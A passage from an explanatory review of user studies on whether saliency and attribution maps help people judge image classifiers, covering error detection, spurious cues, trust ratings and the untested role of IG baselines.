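The maps weakened people's assumption that the network would agree with them. Across all the groups, maps raised the odds of a correct guess about the network's answer by about 54 per cent when the network was wrong, and lowered them by about 43 per cent when it was right. They helped most with errors on familiar things, where people were otherwise most confident that the network would agree with them. Well-chosen examples improved guesses when the network was right but not when it was wrong.

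Part of the benefit came from people doubting the network more in general. With explanations, the share who expected it to be right fell from 85 to 79 per cent when it was right, and from 67 to 56 per cent when it was wrong. The difference between the two cases grew from 18 to 23 points, so people became only a little better at telling errors from correct answers.

The overall improvement therefore depends on the unusually high error rate. If people behaved the same way with a network that was right 90 per cent of the time, explanations would lower their correct guesses from about 80 to 75 per cent. Explanations would make no overall difference if the network were right about 64 per cent of the time. People might well behave differently if errors were rare, but the overall improvement shouldn't be expected to carry over to an accurate classifier.

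### Agreeing with wrong predictions

In ordinary use, people see the classifier's prediction and decide whether to accept it. Maps can make them less sceptical. In HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, maps led people to accept wrong predictions. Müller thinks this happened because the maps looked nearly identical for right and wrong predictions. A map that highlights the object seems to confirm the label, although it would look much the same for another label.

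HIVE also included a harder task, in which people saw maps for four classes without the class names and had to pick one. They did better than random guessing, but this is weak evidence for the maps because nothing else distinguished the four options.

Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked people whether a label fitted a picture. Maps didn't improve their answers for everyday objects, and AI experts gained no more from them than laypeople did. For dog breeds, maps made no difference overall, but they made answers worse when the pictures were adversarial (altered to fool the classifier). Attribution maps were less helpful than similar pictures from the training data, and no more helpful than maps that were computed without the classifier and showed whatever stands out in the photograph.

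Their study also found that automatic scores of how well a map matches the area people consider important were poor predictors of which maps would help people. HIVE found the same, and other studies in Müller's review found a similar mismatch between faithfulness scores and how much the maps helped. A method that scores well on deletion or on overlap with the object may therefore be no more useful to people than one that scores worse.

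These effects also occur in doctors. Sayres and colleagues (2019) showed eye specialists a network's grades for diabetic eye disease, along with IG maps. The maps improved diagnoses when the disease was present, but led doctors to diagnose it in healthy eyes. This is probably because even a healthy eye's map has a brightest area, and a doctor who sees a highlighted spot is likely to look for something wrong there.

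Maps can also interfere with how people use a classifier's confidence. In a study by Cau and colleagues (2023), people with maps agreed more often with uncertain predictions and less often with confident ones. Both changes are in the wrong direction, which is especially unfortunate because confidence was the better warning of errors in the chest radiograph study described in the previous section.

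Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) found a smaller effect in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*. They showed 163 people a set of 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs, each with a similar training picture as an explanation. For half of the photographs, a box marked the most important region in both pictures. People then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the label was correct.

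The box made little difference for most errors, but it raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04 for four ambiguous photographs in one of the two sets. One example was a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". The box showed that the network had responded to the lemon, so the label seemed more reasonable, and arguably it was. This evidence is weak, because the researchers singled out the ambiguous photographs after seeing the data and used a one-sided test (p = 0.036).

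### Noticing that a classifier relies on a bad cue

Müller found the most consistent benefits when people used maps to find spurious features. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, people with maps were more likely to report that a classifier relied on a bias. Professional developers also said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a classifier was using.

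Noticing a cue is only useful if it changes what people do, however. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling it. These are the median ratings for three of the networks:

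| Maps | Normal network | Relies on the background | Trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| IG | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most testers said that the maps for the background-reliant network did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They were much firmer in rejecting the network with wrong training labels and two others that also made obvious mistakes. For these three networks, they relied overwhelmingly on the predictions and seldom mentioned the maps. Predictions about dogs were easy to judge, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely more on maps in a field they don't know.

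With IG, the testers gave the normal network and the background-reliant one the same median rating. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the ratings differed by two points. The experiment had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the maps.

The larger study that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2022 included such a group. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told some of them that the network might rely on a spurious cue and told the others nothing. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, which scores how much a named concept, such as "hospital tag", affects a prediction, and the other was a list of the most influential training pictures. The median recommendations, again from 1 to 5, were:

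| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, because people who saw them did not reject the faulty network even after a warning. Only people who used TCAV and had received the warning rejected it. The conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep faulty networks out of hospitals, since a rating of 3 is neutral and does not reject the network.

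But the maps did have some effect. People who saw only predictions were as willing to recommend the faulty network as the normal one, or more so. People who saw maps gave the faulty network a median rating one point lower, with or without a warning. Their doubt was limited to the faulty network, unlike the general doubt in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The medians are too coarse to show much more. The drop for the faulty network was statistically significant only among people who had not received a warning.

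Even experts can draw the wrong conclusion from a map that shows the cue clearly. Balayn and colleagues (2022) found that people tend to judge the features a classifier used as relevant if its prediction was correct and irrelevant if it was wrong. This is a serious problem with spurious features, because a classifier that relies on a watermark gets most watermarked pictures right. They also found that developers tended to stop looking after a few examples revealed an apparent problem, and so could miss others.

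### Decisions and ratings of trust

Many studies ask people how much they trust or like a map, which is easier than measuring whether it helps them. Müller left out studies that measured only these ratings, because people who rate a map highly often don't perform well with it.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students plain gradient maps from three versions of a network and asked whether each map made them trust the classification. One version had ordinary training, another had adversarial training, which makes the maps cleaner, and the third added some smoothing inside the network. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing.

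But the networks with cleaner maps were less accurate. Half of the pictures in the study came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, on which accuracy was 90.9 per cent with ordinary training and 80.8 per cent with smoothing. The rest came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, on which accuracy was 89.9 and 80.3 per cent. So the students placed the most trust in a network that made about twice as many mistakes as the one with ordinary training. They didn't have to make any decisions, so the study can't show whether this trust would have misled them, but it does show that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether a classifier deserves trust.

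Two studies from 2025 measured people's decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, experts who already had explanations in terms of named concepts were right 75 per cent of the time without maps and 81.7 per cent with them. A one-sided test gave p = 0.09, so the improvement may be due to chance.

In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants checked whether software had correctly aligned a flat medical image with a three-dimensional scan. They were right 54.7 per cent of the time on their own and 68.1 per cent of the time with an AI's verdict and explanations. Most of the benefit came when the AI was right, and participants struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. They nevertheless rated the AI as more trustworthy and helpful with explanations than without.

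### What might make maps more helpful

A map can help people notice an error only if it looks different when the classifier is wrong. Such a difference is more likely when the classifier has relied on a tag or the background than when it has confused two similar breeds.

Showing maps for several classes can help only if people can tell the maps apart. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, tested this with groups of 20 to 25 people who knew some machine learning. For each photograph of an animal, participants saw maps for the network's four most probable classes and tried to pick the one for the true class. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

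Grad-CAM did best, at 43.9 per cent. A contrastive method, which subtracts the evidence for other classes, reached 35.8 per cent, and the plain gradient 31.7 per cent. IG was at 22.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Contrastive maps should in principle have had an advantage here, but Grad-CAM's broad patches may have been easier to read.

They also showed people misclassified photographs with two maps, one for the predicted class and one for the true class, and asked whether the maps justified the mistake. The average ratings for nine methods were between 3.11 and 3.38 on a five-point scale, so people neither agreed nor disagreed much. FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from several layers, had the second-highest rating, but people who used it to pick the true class were right only 23.7 per cent of the time. A map can evidently seem to justify an error even when people can't tell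 which class it explains.

Adding information about what the classifier detected, not just where, looks more promising. In every study in Müller's review that combined maps with concepts or similar training examples, the combination did better than maps alone. But researchers usually ran these studies to promote a new method, so the comparisons may not have been neutral.

Training could also help people learn when to distrust a classifier, though the evidence shows only that maps can teach people to classify images. Two studies used maps as feedback while people learned to distinguish similar species, and the learners did better on later tests. Learning when to distrust a classifier would probably require feedback on its errors, which Yang and colleagues didn't give. In the study of faulty networks, a warning alone didn't help the people who saw SmoothGrad maps.

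### The untested role of the baseline

The studies with people barely address the choice of baseline. Müller doesn't list it among the factors that varied in the 68 studies. More than half of them used Grad-CAM, which needs no baseline image, and only about 15 per cent used IG.

The study by Samuel and colleagues comes closest to comparing baselines. In their ratings of misclassified photographs, Gradient SHAP, which averages over many baselines, scored highest (3.38), and IG, which uses one, scored lowest (3.11). The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the answers, which was more than 1, and Samuel and colleagues don't report which baselines either method used.

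IG also did badly when people had to make decisions. In 2020, people using IG maps gave normal and background-reliant networks equal ratings. Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found that people with IG maps did no better than guessing at whether a classifier relied on an artefact in the data, while people with Grad-CAM maps did better. A black baseline that hid part of the cue could produce this result, but so could the fine, scattered dots of a typical IG map, which are hard to read with any baseline.

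Changing the baseline may make little difference to people. When Chu and colleagues deliberately distorted the maps in their experiment with faces, people's age estimates were just as accurate, but the undistorted maps hadn't helped with that task either. Müller and colleagues (2024) later used simulated explanations in a quality control experiment where people looked for visual defects, and found that people did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. Checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark also depends on location, so a baseline that hides the watermark could do real harm there.
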